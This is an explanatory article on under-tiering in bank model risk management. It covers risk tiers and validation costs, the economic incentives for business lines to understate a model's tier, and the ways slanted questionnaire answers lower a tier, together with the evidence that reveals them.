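# Under-tiering of models in banks: incentives, methods and detection

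## What is a model's risk tier, and what does a low tier save?

Banks use models, quantitative methods that turn data into estimates, to decide who gets a loan, how much to set aside for losses and which payments look like money laundering. Model risk is the danger that a wrong model, or a sound one put to the wrong use, can lead to bad decisions and large losses. *Model risk tiering* (Kiritz, Ravitz and Levonian, 2019) cites AXA Rosenberg, an investment firm that regulators found had concealed a model error. The firm paid $217 million to clients and a $25 million fine, and lost most of the assets it managed. The main defence against model risk is validation, in which people who did not build a model check whether it is sound and fit for its use.

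Validation takes scarce, expensive staff, and a large bank may have hundreds or thousands of models. Banks therefore sort their models into risk tiers, usually three or four. The riskiest models go in tier 1 and get the most checking. Models in the bottom tier get much less, and at some banks they get no validation at all. Under-tiering means giving a model a lower tier than the bank's own rules imply, deliberately or by mistake. The facts used to set a tier usually come from the part of the bank that wants to use the model, so under-tiering is a problem of incentives as well as measurement.

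### What counts as a model

A credit score is the most familiar example. A lender enters facts about an applicant, such as missed payments and existing debts, into a formula fitted to past borrowers' records. The formula returns a number that ranks the applicant by the chance of repayment. The number is only an estimate, but the lender acts on it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, wrote examination guidance on credit scoring models in 1997 and withdrew it only in April 2026, with its *Model Risk Management* (2026).

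An error in a capital model can affect a whole loan portfolio, not just the one applicant or kind of applicant that a faulty credit score may misjudge. Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, so that shareholders absorb losses before depositors do. They let some banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. For a loan book, those models estimate the probability that a borrower defaults, the amount the borrower would owe at default, and the share of it the bank would lose. A regulatory formula turns these estimates into a capital requirement, so if they are too low, the bank holds too little capital.

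The current US definition of a model comes from *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), which the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued on April 17, 2026. It replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 letter on which banks in many countries had based their own rules. The agencies now define a model as a "complex" quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to produce numerical estimates from input data. This definition excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules without such theory. The guidance also does not cover generative or agentic AI.

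The word "complex" is new. SR 11-7 covered any quantitative method that fitted the rest of the description, according to the wording in Deloitte's *EMEA Model Risk Management Survey 2025* (2025), a study of 87 banks in Europe, the Middle East and South Africa. The UK's bank supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority, has a still wider definition for banks that use their own capital models. Under its *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), a model may take expert judgement as input and give a qualitative answer as output. The same tool can therefore count as a model under the UK principles but not under the US guidance, and a tool that is not a model needs no tier.

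### Owners, validators and the three lines

Each model has a model owner, the person in the business who is responsible for it. The Prudential Regulation Authority holds owners accountable for ensuring that the model is in the correct tier, receives validation that matches the tier, and is recorded accurately in the model inventory, the bank's register of models. The owner must also give validators the information they need. In Deloitte's survey, 95% of banks had clearly defined the role. About half (52%) usually gave it to someone from the team that develops models, and 34% to someone who uses the model or reports its results.

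Banks describe the division of labour as three lines. The first line is the business, which uses models and often builds them. The second line is the risk function, which challenges the business and includes the validators and, normally, the team that runs the tiering system. The third line is internal audit. Under SR 26-2, auditors judge whether the bank's practices are rigorous and whether staff follow the policies, but they generally do not repeat validations. RMA (2024), a bankers' association survey of 100 senior risk leaders, mostly at North American banks, found that 74% of model developers sat in the lines of business, while 85% of institutions kept validation in an independent control group.

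Even when validators are independent of the business, a model's tier still depends on information the business supplies. Kiritz, Ravitz and Levonian, drawing on their experience as consultants and former bank supervisors, describe the usual procedure. The second line sends out a questionnaire about each model's uses, size and construction. Model owners and their staff, who are in the first line, collect the answers, often from the people who use the model. The second line then checks that the answers are complete and reasonable, runs them through a tiering tool and generally signs off the result.

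### From exposure and purpose to a tier

Under SR 26-2, a model's risk depends on a few factors, including exposure and purpose, which together make up its materiality. Exposure is how much the model's output influences the bank's decisions, and the bank can quantify it, for instance by the size of the loan portfolio the model covers. Purpose is a matter of judgement, but a model that helps the bank meet a regulatory requirement or manage its financial risks generally ranks above one that does neither. Either exposure or purpose can be enough to justify closer oversight.

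Inherent risk comes from a model's complexity, the number and importance of its assumptions, the quality of its inputs and the limits of its data. The agencies ask banks to consider inherent risk in the context of materiality but give no formula for combining the two. A short, well-understood equation that feeds the capital calculation for a huge mortgage book has low inherent risk but high materiality, while an elaborate machine-learning model that picks the recipients of a mailshot has high inherent risk but low materiality. Banks settle such cases with decision trees or scorecards, which turn answers to questions about a model into a tier.

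Firms agree to some extent on how to rank models by purpose. Kiritz and colleagues report that most firms put direct mail, budgeting and staff pay at the bottom. Many put financial accounting and regulatory reporting at the top, including loan-loss allowances, supervisory stress tests and regulatory capital. Some firms rank pricing and day-to-day risk management equally high, while others rank them lower.

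Most banks rate a model's risk before any controls are applied. If the rating took account of validation, a well-validated model would drop to a lower tier, get less validation, become riskier and rise again. Tiers are also relative to the bank. A bank with $1 billion in assets sets its exposure thresholds far below those of a bank with $1 trillion, so a Tier 3 model at the larger bank may cover more money than a Tier 1 model at the smaller one.

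When a US bank deems a model immaterial, the lowest rating, it can limit its work to identifying the model, monitoring its performance, and watching for conditions that might make it material. The Prudential Regulation Authority is stricter and expects an independent review of every model, though the extent of the review depends on the tier.

### One model in two tiers

Suppose a bank sorts its models into three tiers, and one model predicts which small businesses will default on their loans. The model belongs in Tier 1 if the bank uses the predictions to set its loss reserve on $4 billion of lending, but the same model, with the same code and mathematics, belongs in Tier 3 if the bank uses them only to choose which customers get a letter about overdrafts.

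The bank generally cannot use a Tier 1 model until it has been validated. The US agencies allow exceptions, such as for an urgent business need, but then expect the bank to tell those affected about the model's limitations and to consider controls such as a cap on its use. The validators examine the choice of data, assumptions and method. They compare predicted defaults with actual ones and the model with an alternative, and they change the inputs to see how far the output moves. The model's owner must supply documents that would let an outside expert understand the model and reproduce its results, which is the standard the UK supervisor sets. At this invented bank, a senior risk committee decides whether to approve the model and may demand changes first.

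In Tier 3, the same model might go into use after one validator reads the developer's own test results and the head of the unit signs a short form. If the bank considers the model immaterial, an inventory entry and a monitoring plan may be enough.

Policies differ in how many decisions depend on a model's tier. PwC's *Model Risk Management in 2024* (2025), a survey of 65 banks, insurers and other financial institutions, found that 82% sorted their models into tiers. Respondents most often used the tier to set how often they validated a model (79%) and how much the validation covered (74%). Fewer used it to set how often they monitored the model (58%), what they reported to committees and senior management (47%) or the scope of approval (42%).

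Figures on frequency by tier come from the RMA survey and from ProSight (2026), an industry association's survey that closed before the agencies issued SR 26-2.

| Practice | Highest tier | Lowest tier |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly review, RMA 2024 | More than 90% of respondents | Just above 80% |
| Yearly review, ProSight 2026 | More than 75% | More than half |
| Full validation, RMA 2024 | Half every two years, a quarter every year, a quarter less often | Just over half every five years |
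| Full validation, ProSight 2026 | About three in four at least every two years | About 30% do not validate |

ProSight words the last figure in two ways. It says in one place that about 30% of institutions "do not validate" their lowest-risk models, and in another that nearly one in three do not validate them on a regular schedule. Under the second wording, those institutions may still validate a model when it changes.

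A low tier saves more on validations than on the yearly review, which differs less between tiers. The review is lighter than a validation, but 68% of RMA's respondents said a review had sometimes led straight to one. A low tier makes validations both less frequent and less thorough, and the two effects multiply. Suppose a full validation takes 60 working days and a light one takes 10 (both figures are invented). Over ten years, a Tier 1 model validated every two years needs five full validations, or 300 days, while a Tier 3 model validated every five years needs two light ones, or 20 days.

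A low tier also tends to be reassessed less often. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects validators to reassess a model's tier, and the information behind it, each time they validate or revalidate the model, so if validation happens every five years, this reassessment does too.

### What validation costs, and how many models sit in each tier

There are no good public figures for the hours or money that a validation takes in each tier. The closest substitutes are staff counts. At banks with more than $250 billion in assets, RMA found an average of 115 people working on internal validation in 2024, and respondents there wanted 18 more. Across banks of all sizes, 69% named cost as an obstacle to expanding validation and 56% named talent. An earlier survey of 53 firms, RMA's *The Risk Management Association Survey of Model Risk Management* (2023), put the median at two developers for every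 validator. McKinsey's *The evolution of model risk management* includes a figure often cited in this context, a global bank's capital budget for models that rises from €7 million to €51 million in four years. That budget covers spending on models in general, so it doesn't show what a validation costs.

The number of models helps explain the strain. Deloitte found an average of 58 models at small banks, 132 at medium-sized banks and 365 at large ones. These averages exclude the biggest outliers, including one bank with 3,774 models. Respondents validated 39% of their models every year and 27% only every five years, once or never. Deloitte did not break these shares down by tier.

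RMA reported in 2024 that banks' models split almost evenly, on average, between high, moderate and low risk. As a rule of thumb from their consulting work, Kiritz and colleagues suggest that a tier with fewer than about 10% of a bank's models is probably too narrow to be useful, and a high tier with more than 30 to 40% is probably too broad. An even three-way split fits within those limits, but an average can hide banks with very few high-tier models. Figures for individual banks seldom become public. Global Credit Data, a data consortium, asked 18 banks how they tier but gave the results only to the participants (*GCD Model Tiering Survey Results Released*, 2024). Outsiders therefore have little to compare a bank's tiers with. Even an inventory of mostly low-tier models would not prove under-tiering, since some banks do have many minor models.

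### Correct, mistaken or understated

Low tiers serve a legitimate purpose, so a manager who argues for a lower tier may be right. Kiritz and colleagues observed an institution that validated every model to the same high standard. Its validators could not keep up, and the delays significantly impeded the business. In *Lower-risk models face excessive reviews, banks say*, a 2026 article in the trade publication Risk.net, banks similarly object to spending scarce resources on models of limited importance.

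It can be hard to tell from the inventory whether a low tier is correct, an honest mistake or a deliberate understatement. The invented small-business model has the same entry, "marketing" and "Tier 3", in all three cases. If the bank uses the model only to choose who gets a letter, the tier is correct. If the finance department has begun to use the predictions for the loss reserve and nobody has told the owner, the model is under-tiered through an honest mistake. If the owner knows about that use and leaves "marketing" in place to avoid a Tier 1 validation, the understatement is deliberate.

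A model can end up in the wrong tier for many innocent reasons. Kiritz and colleagues note that respondents read the same question differently, however carefully the second line drafts it. Users may rely on a model more than planned, or the business it serves may grow quickly. Staff also find new uses for a model, correct errors in the data or change their minds about a subjective score. A move to a higher tier is therefore only weak evidence that anyone hid anything.

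A reviewer who knows the true facts about a model can tell whether it is under-tiered by applying the bank's own rules. Proving that the owner under-tiered it on purpose also requires evidence of what the owner knew when answering the questionnaire. Some banks ask owners to attest that their answers are accurate, but generally only on a "best efforts" basis. An owner who never asked the finance department could sign such a statement in good faith.

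## When does it pay a business line to get a model rated too low?

A model owner who supplies the facts used to set a tier can weigh the saving from a low tier against the cost of a later correction. The saving, S, is the cost of a fuller validation plus the value of avoiding the delay it brings. If someone corrects the tier, which happens with probability p, the owner loses S and pays an extra cost, F. The expected gain from under-tiering is therefore (1 − p)S − pF, which is positive whenever p is below S/(S + F).

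Banks don't publish these quantities, so the figures below are invented. If S is $600,000 and F is $400,000, the break-even value of p is 60%. An owner who puts the chance of correction at 30% can expect to gain $300,000 by under-tiering. If F is $5.4 million instead, the break-even value drops to 10%, and the same owner can expect to lose $1.2 million.

The saving S is largest where the tiers differ most in the work they require, as they do at a US bank that does not validate immaterial models. Delay may matter more to the owner than the cost of validation, because the business line probably doesn't pay the validators in an independent group but does lose revenue when a launch is late. An owner who can get the exception for urgent business needs saves less from a low rating.

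Much of F is rework. Kiritz and colleagues report that developers often ask for a tier before or while they build a model, so that they can tailor their work to the tier's requirements. If the second line later moves the model up, the developers have to bring it to a standard they did not build it for. In the United States, outside sanctions probably add little to F. The agencies say in SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, that they will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it, although they may still act against violations of law or unsafe practices that stem from poor management of model risk. Any penalty for the owner beyond rework therefore depends mostly on the bank's own rules for pay, promotion and discipline.

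### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that correcting the tier cancels the whole saving and that the same owner is still there to pay for the correction. Both assumptions can fail. A business that launched a product six months early keeps the profit from those months even if the bank later corrects the tier. And because some banks validate their lowest-tier models only every five years, the manager who answered the questionnaire may have changed jobs before anyone examines the answers closely, leaving a successor to pay for the validation and the rework.

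Suppose $400,000 of the $600,000 saving comes from the early launch. If the owner keeps that money after a correction, they lose only the other $200,000 plus F, so the break-even value of p rises to $600,000 divided by ($200,000 + F). If the owner instead has a 50% chance of leaving before the correction, they bear only half the expected cost, and the original break-even value doubles.

| Invented case | Break-even p if F = $400,000 | Break-even p if F = $5.4 million |
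|---|---|---|
| Correction takes back the whole saving | 60% | 10% |
| Owner keeps the $400,000 from the early launch | 100% | About 11% |
| Owner has an even chance of leaving first | Above 100% | 20% |

A value above 100% means that under-tiering pays even if correction is certain. Either change alone removes the deterrent with the smaller F, but with the larger F, under-tiering still loses money on average in every row if the chance of correction is above 20%.

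The owner's calculation also leaves out losses caused by the model, which the bank bears. Suppose that skipping the fuller validation raises the chance of a $50 million loss by two percentage points. This adds $1 million to the bank's expected losses, more than the $600,000 saved, but the owner may pay none of it. Under-tiering can therefore benefit the owner even when it leaves the bank worse off.

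Other omitted factors make under-tiering less attractive. An owner caught once by the second line can expect harder questions about every later model. Many managers would also turn down a gamble that could get them fired, even if they would gain on average. *Banks Next Top Model* (2022), a study of the rules for market risk models, reaches a similar result for banks, finding that the optimal penalty is smaller for more risk-averse banks. Validation can also benefit the business, because the owner of a pricing model loses money if the model is wrong and may welcome a second opinion.

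The formula also assumes that under-tiering is deliberate, but an owner who never asks whether the finance department uses the model saves just as much as one who asks and hides the answer. The owner who never asks probably also faces a lower F, because it is harder to punish someone who acted in good faith.

### Incentives in the second line

The second line should resist ratings that are too low, but each low rating reduces its own work. The overloaded validators whom Kiritz and colleagues observed tried to exclude all nonstatistical models from the bank's framework. This caused significant trouble with supervisors over judgement-based models that the bank used to detect money laundering and to run stress tests, which estimate losses in a severe downturn. Excluding a model differs from under-tiering it, but the motive was similar, since a model outside the framework takes even less of the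 validators' time than one in the bottom tier.

A backlog can also influence the design of the tiering tool. A bank's first attempt often puts too many models in the top tier, and Kiritz and colleagues advise adjusting the tool until it separates them better. Their advice is reasonable, but a second line with a backlog would want the same adjustment however risky the models were. When a bank replaces an old tool, it often tunes the new one to reproduce the existing tiers, partly to limit the extra work. If owners had persuaded the bank to give some models lower ratings under the old system, the new tool may preserve those ratings.

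Banks also face pressure to rate models higher. A validator who leaves a risky model in Tier 3 has more to explain than one who checks a harmless model too thoroughly. Examiners may suggest that every stress-testing model belongs in Tier 1, and some banks build such rules into their tools. In a sample scorecard from Kiritz and colleagues, a model with 59 points out of 100 would normally be in Tier 2, but it goes into Tier 1 because the bank uses it for capital stress tests. An owner who has already done the work for Tier 1 may also not want a downgrade, because it could make that work look wasted.

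The second line will probably lean towards rating models too high if it worries more about its examiners than its backlog, and too low otherwise. The US agencies have said they will not criticise non-compliance alone, which is likely to weaken the pressure to rate models too high.

### Why closer monitoring can leave a bank knowing less

*Regulating a Model* (Leitner and Yilmaz, 2016) studies a regulator who decides whether a bank may make an investment but has to rely on the bank's own models to judge it. Like the owner who never asks the finance department, the bank chooses how much to find out. It can build two models and show the regulator only one, unless the regulator monitors the bank and sees both.

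In their numerical example, the bank owes $1 and holds $1 in cash plus some other assets. It can spend the cash on a project that returns either $2 or nothing. There are four equally likely states of the world, which differ in the project's chance of success and the value of the other assets. The regulator wants the project to go ahead only if its expected profit is positive. The shareholders have a further reason to invest, because the lenders bear part of the loss if the project fails and the bank cannot repay its debt in full.

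| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 10% | 40% | 40% | 80% |
| Value of other assets | $0.30 | $0.30 | $0.80 | $1.00 |
| Project's expected profit | −$0.80 | −$0.20 | −$0.20 | $0.60 |
| Expected loss passed to lenders | $0.63 | $0.42 | $0.12 | $0 |
| Shareholders' expected gain | −$0.17 | $0.22 | −$0.08 | $0.60 |

The regulator would approve the project only in state 4. The shareholders also want it in state 2, where they gain at the lenders' expense.

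The bank can build a precise model, which identifies the state, or a crude one, which only separates state 1 from the other three. If the regulator sees everything, the precise model gets the bank approval only in state 4, which is worth 0.25 × $0.60 = $0.15 to shareholders on average. The crude model gets it approval in states 2, 3 and 4, because the project's average profit across those three is positive. This is worth 0.25 × ($0.22 − $0.08 + $0.60) = $0.185 on average. The monitored bank therefore builds only the crude model, so it has no more precise information to conceal from the regulator.

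If the regulator commits to not looking, the bank builds both models and shows only the crude one. It uses the precise one to stay out of state 3, where its shareholders would lose. The regulator cares about the combined expected gain to shareholders and lenders, which rises from $0.05 to $0.10.

The answer changes if the bank owes $0.80 instead of $1. Shareholders can then pass less of the loss to lenders, and the precise model is worth more to them than the crude one ($0.15 against $0.125) even when the regulator sees everything. The regulator should monitor this bank, because it will build the precise model even if it is monitored.

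In the general version of the theory, the regulator chooses a probability of monitoring, and the bank learns the same amount or less as that probability rises. Full monitoring is best when the bank has a great deal to gain from information, because it will produce the information even if it is always monitored. Full monitoring is also best when the bank has very little to gain, because the bank would then produce information only if the regulator almost never monitored, and the regulator would learn hardly anything from it. Between these extremes, the regulator can do better by monitoring less often.

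The finding about deliberate ignorance applies well to tiering. If every use that an owner records can raise the tier, the owner has a reason not to look for them. Penalties can make this worse. Leitner and Yilmaz discuss, without a formal analysis, a penalty that applies only when a bank knowingly made a bad investment. They argue that it can discourage the bank from finding out, much as monitoring does. By the same logic, a bank that punishes only owners who knew their answers were false may end up with more owners who don't know. A penalty for every failed investment would lead the bank to learn more, but might also deter it from some good projects.

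The argument for monitoring less often applies less well to tiering. It depends on the bank using the hidden information to make better decisions for itself, but a model's owner gains almost nothing from knowing that the model belongs in a higher tier. Full monitoring is best when the information has so little value to its holder. The second line can also get some facts about tiers elsewhere, for example from the department that receives the model's output. Developers' own test results are different, because developers need them to build a good model and may run fewer tests that could expose problems if every result can count against them.

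An opinion article in a French trade review, Revue Banque's *Risk Management*, describes a similar decline at real banks. It claims that banks developed internal models to assess their risks as well as possible, but have gradually damaged them since supervisors began using the results to adjust capital requirements. In the article's account, banks altered the models to make their need for capital look smaller. A second theory examines this motive directly.

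### Why a bank might choose an optimistic model

*Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation* (Colliard, 2015) considers a bank that knows which of several plausible models is right but can report a different one. The regulator sets the capital requirement according to the reported model. With $8 billion of capital (an invented figure), a bank can lend $100 billion if the requirement is 8% and $160 billion if it is 5%. Because shareholders do not bear the losses that remain once the bank has failed, the bank wants to lend more than is good for society, and an optimistic model lets it do so. Misreporting is limited because it also harms the bank, and the harm grows with the distance between the reported model and the true one. This harm represents the time it takes to convince a supervisor and the bad decisions that a wrong model may cause.

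A regulator can remove the incentive to understate risk by penalizing a bank when its losses turn out to be unlikely under the model it reported. A bank that reports low risk then pays if its losses are high. If the models make clearly different predictions, the regulator can set penalties that make honest reporting the bank's best choice, even when misreporting has no other cost.

Such penalties may fail when the models disagree only about extreme losses. A bank that reported an optimistic model holds little capital, so by the time its losses are large enough to discredit the model, it has failed and cannot pay. The evidence also arrives slowly. Colliard notes in an earlier draft, *Rational blinders* (2013), that the formula for credit risk aims for enough capital to cover a year's losses with 99.9% probability. If a bank understated its risk tenfold, a regulator who looked only for losses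 above that level would wait a hundred years on average to see one. The regulator could instead demand enough capital to keep the bank solvent until the evidence arrives, or reward banks for reporting high risk, but both are costly.

If the regulator cannot use penalties, the best remedy in Colliard's theory is to make capital requirements respond less to the reported model. A slightly more optimistic report then lowers the requirement too little for the gain to exceed the cost of misreporting. The published version (Colliard, 2019) adds audits, which also deter optimistic models. In that version, the supervisor makes the requirements less sensitive to risk so that it can spend less on auditing.

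Tiers work in the opposite way, because the requirements jump at each boundary. In the sample scorecard from Kiritz and colleagues, Tier 1 starts at 80 points. The owner of a model just above that threshold can gain the whole of S with a small misstatement, while the owner of a model with 95 points would need a large one. Owners who know the threshold can judge how large a misstatement they need. Kiritz and colleagues still recommend a transparent process, so that developers know what standard to meet and staff accept the results. Zhao (2023), in *Regulatory Model Secrecy and Bank Reporting Discretion*, analyses a similar trade-off for regulators. Disclosing a regulator's model helps banks understand how their assets would perform in different economic conditions, but it also leads banks with undesirable assets to manipulate their reports.

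Colliard's remedy suggests narrowing the gap between what the tiers require, which would reduce S, but validators would then spend more time on minor models or less on important ones. How a bank narrows the gap also matters. Colliard shows that a minimum capital requirement can backfire when several banks compete. The minimum makes the safest banks lend less, so interest rates rise, and riskier banks that are already above the minimum have more to gain from understating their risk. In tiering, the queue for validation could have an effect similar to that of interest rates. If a bank demands more checks on Tier 3 models without hiring more validators, Tier 1 models wait longer and their owners gain more by escaping that tier.

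Late punishment is almost the same problem for tiering as for capital models, except that the model's owner has left by then, rather than the bank having failed. But a bank can check the facts behind a tier without waiting for a loss. A reviewer can find out today whether the finance department uses a model for its loss reserve, whereas it may take a rare disaster to expose an optimistic capital model.

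A bank's shareholders can profit from a capital requirement that is too low, so the whole bank may favour an optimistic model. Under-tiering, by contrast, helps one business line and exposes the rest of the bank to losses, which gives senior managers a reason to make F large. They may not do so if they want fast launches themselves. In the published version of Colliard's paper, a national supervisor may tolerate biased models when a supranational authority has set capital rules that differ from those the supervisor would choose. Similarly, a local risk function might tolerate low tiers if it thinks head office's rules are too strict.

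Colliard's theory also offers a way to tell strategic misreporting from honest error. Strategic misreporting should become more common when demand for loans is high, supervision is weak, or capital requirements react more strongly to reported risk, while honest errors should not depend on how much a bank gains from them. Studies of real banks have found some patterns of this kind. For model tiers, the same reasoning predicts more low ratings when the validation queue is long or a launch is close, but the test is weaker because staff rushing to launch a product also make more honest mistakes.

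## How can a model be described so that it scores too low?

A tiering tool assigns a tier based on a description of the model, most of which comes from the owner, rather than on the model itself. An owner can therefore lower the tier without changing the code, by slanting an answer, leaving one out or letting one go out of date. Kiritz and colleagues explain the tools' questions and how the answers are weighted, but they do not report cases of owners gaming the tools, so most of what can go wrong with a description has to be inferred from the tools' design.

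### Decision trees and scorecards

A few banks use a decision tree. Kiritz and colleagues reproduce one that Mankotia and Joshi published in 2013, which has three yes-or-no questions. The first is whether the model measures risk, price or value. If it doesn't, it is low-tier. If it does, the other two questions are whether the bank uses it for critical decisions or for regulatory or financial reporting, and whether its exposure is above a threshold. The model is high-tier if both answers are yes, moderate if only one is, and low-tier if neither is.

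A single wrong answer can therefore move a model from the high tier to the low tier. The invented small-business model, which sets the loss reserve on $4 billion of lending, is in the high tier if its owner answers truthfully. If the owner leaves out the reserve, the model falls to moderate or low, depending on the exposure the owner reports. If the owner describes it as a mailing tool that doesn't measure risk, it is placed in the low tier after the first question, and nobody asks about the $4 billion. However, a reviewer has only three answers to check.

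Most banks use a scorecard, which gives points for each answer and adds them up. The sample scorecard in Kiritz and colleagues has four factors. Materiality depends on the model's estimated dollar exposure. Regulatory use depends on whether the bank uses the model for anti-money-laundering work, financial reporting or reports to the board. Operations covers the number of users and whether the model runs on end-user software, such as a spreadsheet, or on a system the IT department controls. Complexity covers the number of inputs, the novelty of the method and the product, and links to other models. A model needs 50 points for Tier 2 and 80 for Tier 1.

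Operations can contribute up to 10 points, half for the software and half for the number of users. The first sample model gets 5 points for running on end-user software and 2.5 for being in the second of four bands for number of users. Adding 15 points for materiality, 30 for regulatory use and 16.5 for complexity gives a total of 69, which puts the model in Tier 2.

If the owner leaves out the regulatory use, the model scores 39 and drops to Tier 3. No other factor could cause this drop alone, even if it were reduced to zero.

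| Factor reduced to zero | Score | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69 | 2 |
| Operations | 61.5 | 2 |
| Materiality | 54 | 2 |
| Complexity | 52.5 | 2 |
| Regulatory use | 39 | 3 |

An owner who answers the regulatory question truthfully would have to remove more than 19 of the other 39 points, which means giving inaccurate answers on at least two factors.

A score of 39 would not look odd beside another sample model, which is in Tier 3 with 43 points. But only 33 of those points come from the answers about that model, and model risk staff added the other 10 at their discretion. The sample scorecard lets the head of model risk add up to 50 points, so the second line can correct a score it distrusts. However, it must first suspect a problem, and a small correction may not be enough. Adding 10 points to the understated model would raise its score to 49, one point short of Tier 2.

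Some answers override the score. The model with 59 points that goes into Tier 1 because it is used for capital stress testing would be in Tier 2 if its owner didn't mention that use.

### Understating exposure and use

Banks can measure a model's exposure by book value, market value, the number of customers, or how far values would move if the model were wrong. Suppose a model prices interest-rate swaps, contracts in which two parties exchange interest payments calculated on a notional sum that neither pays. Suppose also that the swaps have a notional sum of $50 billion and a net market value of $40 million. The model would probably count as large under the decision tree, which uses notional exposure, but might count as small under the sample scorecard, which uses book or market value.

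An owner who can choose the measure can get a low score with a true figure. The owner may also do this innocently, by using the figure that was easiest to find or the one that the business normally reports. The choice is visible if similar models in other departments use a different measure. An understated figure should disagree with the bank's accounts.

The damage an error could do would be a better measure of exposure, but Kiritz and colleagues report that firms find it surprisingly hard to estimate. Experts trying to estimate the effect of a catastrophic error often arrive at a very large number or none at all. The model's past effect on results is easier to calculate, though arguably less relevant. After several calm years that effect may be small, and an owner who reports it can defend the answer with real data.

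Leaving out a use has a larger effect in the sample scorecard and is easier to excuse, because the owner may not know that an analyst in the finance department copies the output into a reserve calculation. Most banks give each model one tier that reflects all its uses, so omitting a use removes the points it would have added. Other banks rate each use separately and often apply the requirements of the highest rating. At those banks, omitting the riskiest use removes the rating that would have decided how much checking the model gets.

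A hidden use of a model usually leaves evidence outside the owner's files, such as a data feed to the finance department or a reference to the model in another team's documents. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects banks to compare each model's intended use with its actual use in the model inventory. It also makes users accountable for keeping to the intended purpose, so an analyst at a UK bank who uses a model for something else shares responsibility for the hidden use.

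An owner can also declare every use but play down the model's influence by calling its output advisory. In the decision tree, this could change the answer about critical decisions from yes to no. It could also lower the score at banks that ask how far the final result relies on the model. According to Kiritz and colleagues, the degree of reliance is nearly always a matter of judgement. It does not change the score in the sample scorecard, which has no question about reliance.

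The label is accurate if loan officers weigh the output against other evidence and sometimes reject it. If they follow 990 of every 1,000 recommendations (an invented figure), the model may in effect be making the decisions. The main evidence is the record of overrides, but a low override rate can also mean that the model is usually right. Lowering the tier because someone reviews the output also conflicts with most banks' stated practice of rating models before taking controls into account, since that review is a control.

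### Understating complexity

Complexity is the easiest input to dispute in good faith. Kiritz and colleagues say it is exceedingly difficult to measure objectively and that disagreements over judgements of this kind can be very hard to resolve. A developer who has built ten similar models may sincerely think the eleventh is simple. Another may count 12 inputs because the final equation has 12 terms, although the code builds those terms from 80 raw data fields (both figures are invented).

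The Prudential Regulation Authority asks banks to look at each part of the modelling process, including the quality of the data, the choice of method and how often the bank uses the model. For newer techniques, banks may also consider whether people can understand how the model works and whether it uses unstructured data such as social media posts. These questions make it harder for owners to call a model simple just because its final equation is short.

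Some answers about complexity are easy to check. A reviewer can count the inputs in the code or the documentation. A link between models should appear in the entries for both the model that sends the data and the model that receives it, so if only one owner records the link, the other entry is incomplete. An opinion that the method is "standard" is harder to refute.

### Treating a vendor's model as low risk

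Banks buy many models from vendors, and these can score too low when the owner lacks the information to answer the scorecard's questions. The Federal Reserve and the other US agencies acknowledge that vendors may not disclose their code, data or methods. An owner who can't see how many inputs the model has, or whether the algorithm is new, may leave the question blank or guess low. An owner may also argue that a vendor's model is safe because the vendor has tested it and other banks use it, but this is less likely to lower the score because the sample scorecard gives no discount for it.

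The owner's argument has some merit, since a product that many banks have used for years may contain fewer coding errors than one a bank has just built. But a long record is weak evidence that the model suits this bank's customers, and it does not reduce the amount of lending that depends on the model. The US guidance still applies the principles of model risk management to vendor products. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects a bank to make sure that the vendor's validation meets the bank's own standards, and to validate its own use of the product. Signs that a low rating rests on the vendor's reputation include blank fields and a file that contains the vendor's test results but none from the bank's own customers.

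A similar problem arises when a subsidiary takes a model from its parent company. A model that is minor for the group may be used for most of the subsidiary's lending decisions. The Prudential Regulation Authority lets the subsidiary rely on the parent's validation only if it was rigorous enough for the tier the model would have at the subsidiary alone. A subsidiary that copies the group's tier may under-tier the model even if all the information it gives about the model is correct.

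### Pilots that never end and uses that grow

Calling a live model a pilot lowers its recorded exposure and delays its validation. The owner can say that the model has no settled use yet and report little or no money at stake on the questionnaire. Real pilots are useful because they show how a model performs before much depends on it. For example, a bank might let a new credit model decide 2% of applications for three months (invented figures). The pilot label is misleading when the model decides most applications or the trial has no end date.

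An owner who calls a model a "pilot" may also avoid requesting the exception for urgent business needs, which can come with limits on the model's use. A pilot still belongs in the inventory, since the Prudential Regulation Authority expects banks to record models under development as well as those in use, and the Federal Reserve describes this as common practice. The system that processes applications should show how many real decisions the pilot has been used to make.

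A model can also become under-tiered with no false statement at all, because its use grows and nobody updates the answers. Suppose a bank's scorecard moves models up a tier when they cover more than $1 billion of loans, and a model starts with $600 million. If the portfolio grows by 25% a year, it passes the threshold early in the third year. If the bank reassesses the tier only at the next validation, after five years, the model spends more than two and a half years in a tier that is too low. (All these figures are invented.)

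Portfolio growth is the most innocent of these explanations and probably the hardest to distinguish from deliberate under-tiering. An owner may notice the portfolio pass the $1 billion threshold and not report it, or may never have known where the threshold was. Either way, the evidence is a questionnaire dated before the portfolio grew.

Regular recertification limits the problem. At most of the firms that Kiritz and colleagues observed, staff re-evaluated tiers at least once a year, generally as part of the annual model review that the 2011 US guidance called for. The 2026 guidance drops the annual requirement, as the consulting firm KPMG notes in *From compliance to value*. Banks that review their models less often as a result will notice growth in a model's exposure later, unless they track exposure separately. The agencies still expect a bank to watch for conditions that could make an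 immaterial model material, and to consider extra analysis when it extends a model to a new use.

### Claiming that a tool is not a model

A tool that isn't classed as a model may not appear in the inventory. In the invented ten-year example, moving a model from Tier 1 to Tier 3 saves 280 days of validation, and removing it from the inventory saves only 20 more. The owner gains more from the lower chance that the classification will be corrected, because nobody schedules a reassessment of a tool that isn't in the inventory.

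The 2026 US definition makes it easier for an owner to defend the claim that a tool is not a model. Under the 2011 wording, the owner had to argue that the tool did not apply theory to data or did not produce quantitative estimates. Now the owner can also argue that the tool is not "complex", a word for which the Federal Reserve and the other agencies set no threshold. The owner can also argue that the tool falls under the exclusions for simple arithmetic or fixed rules.

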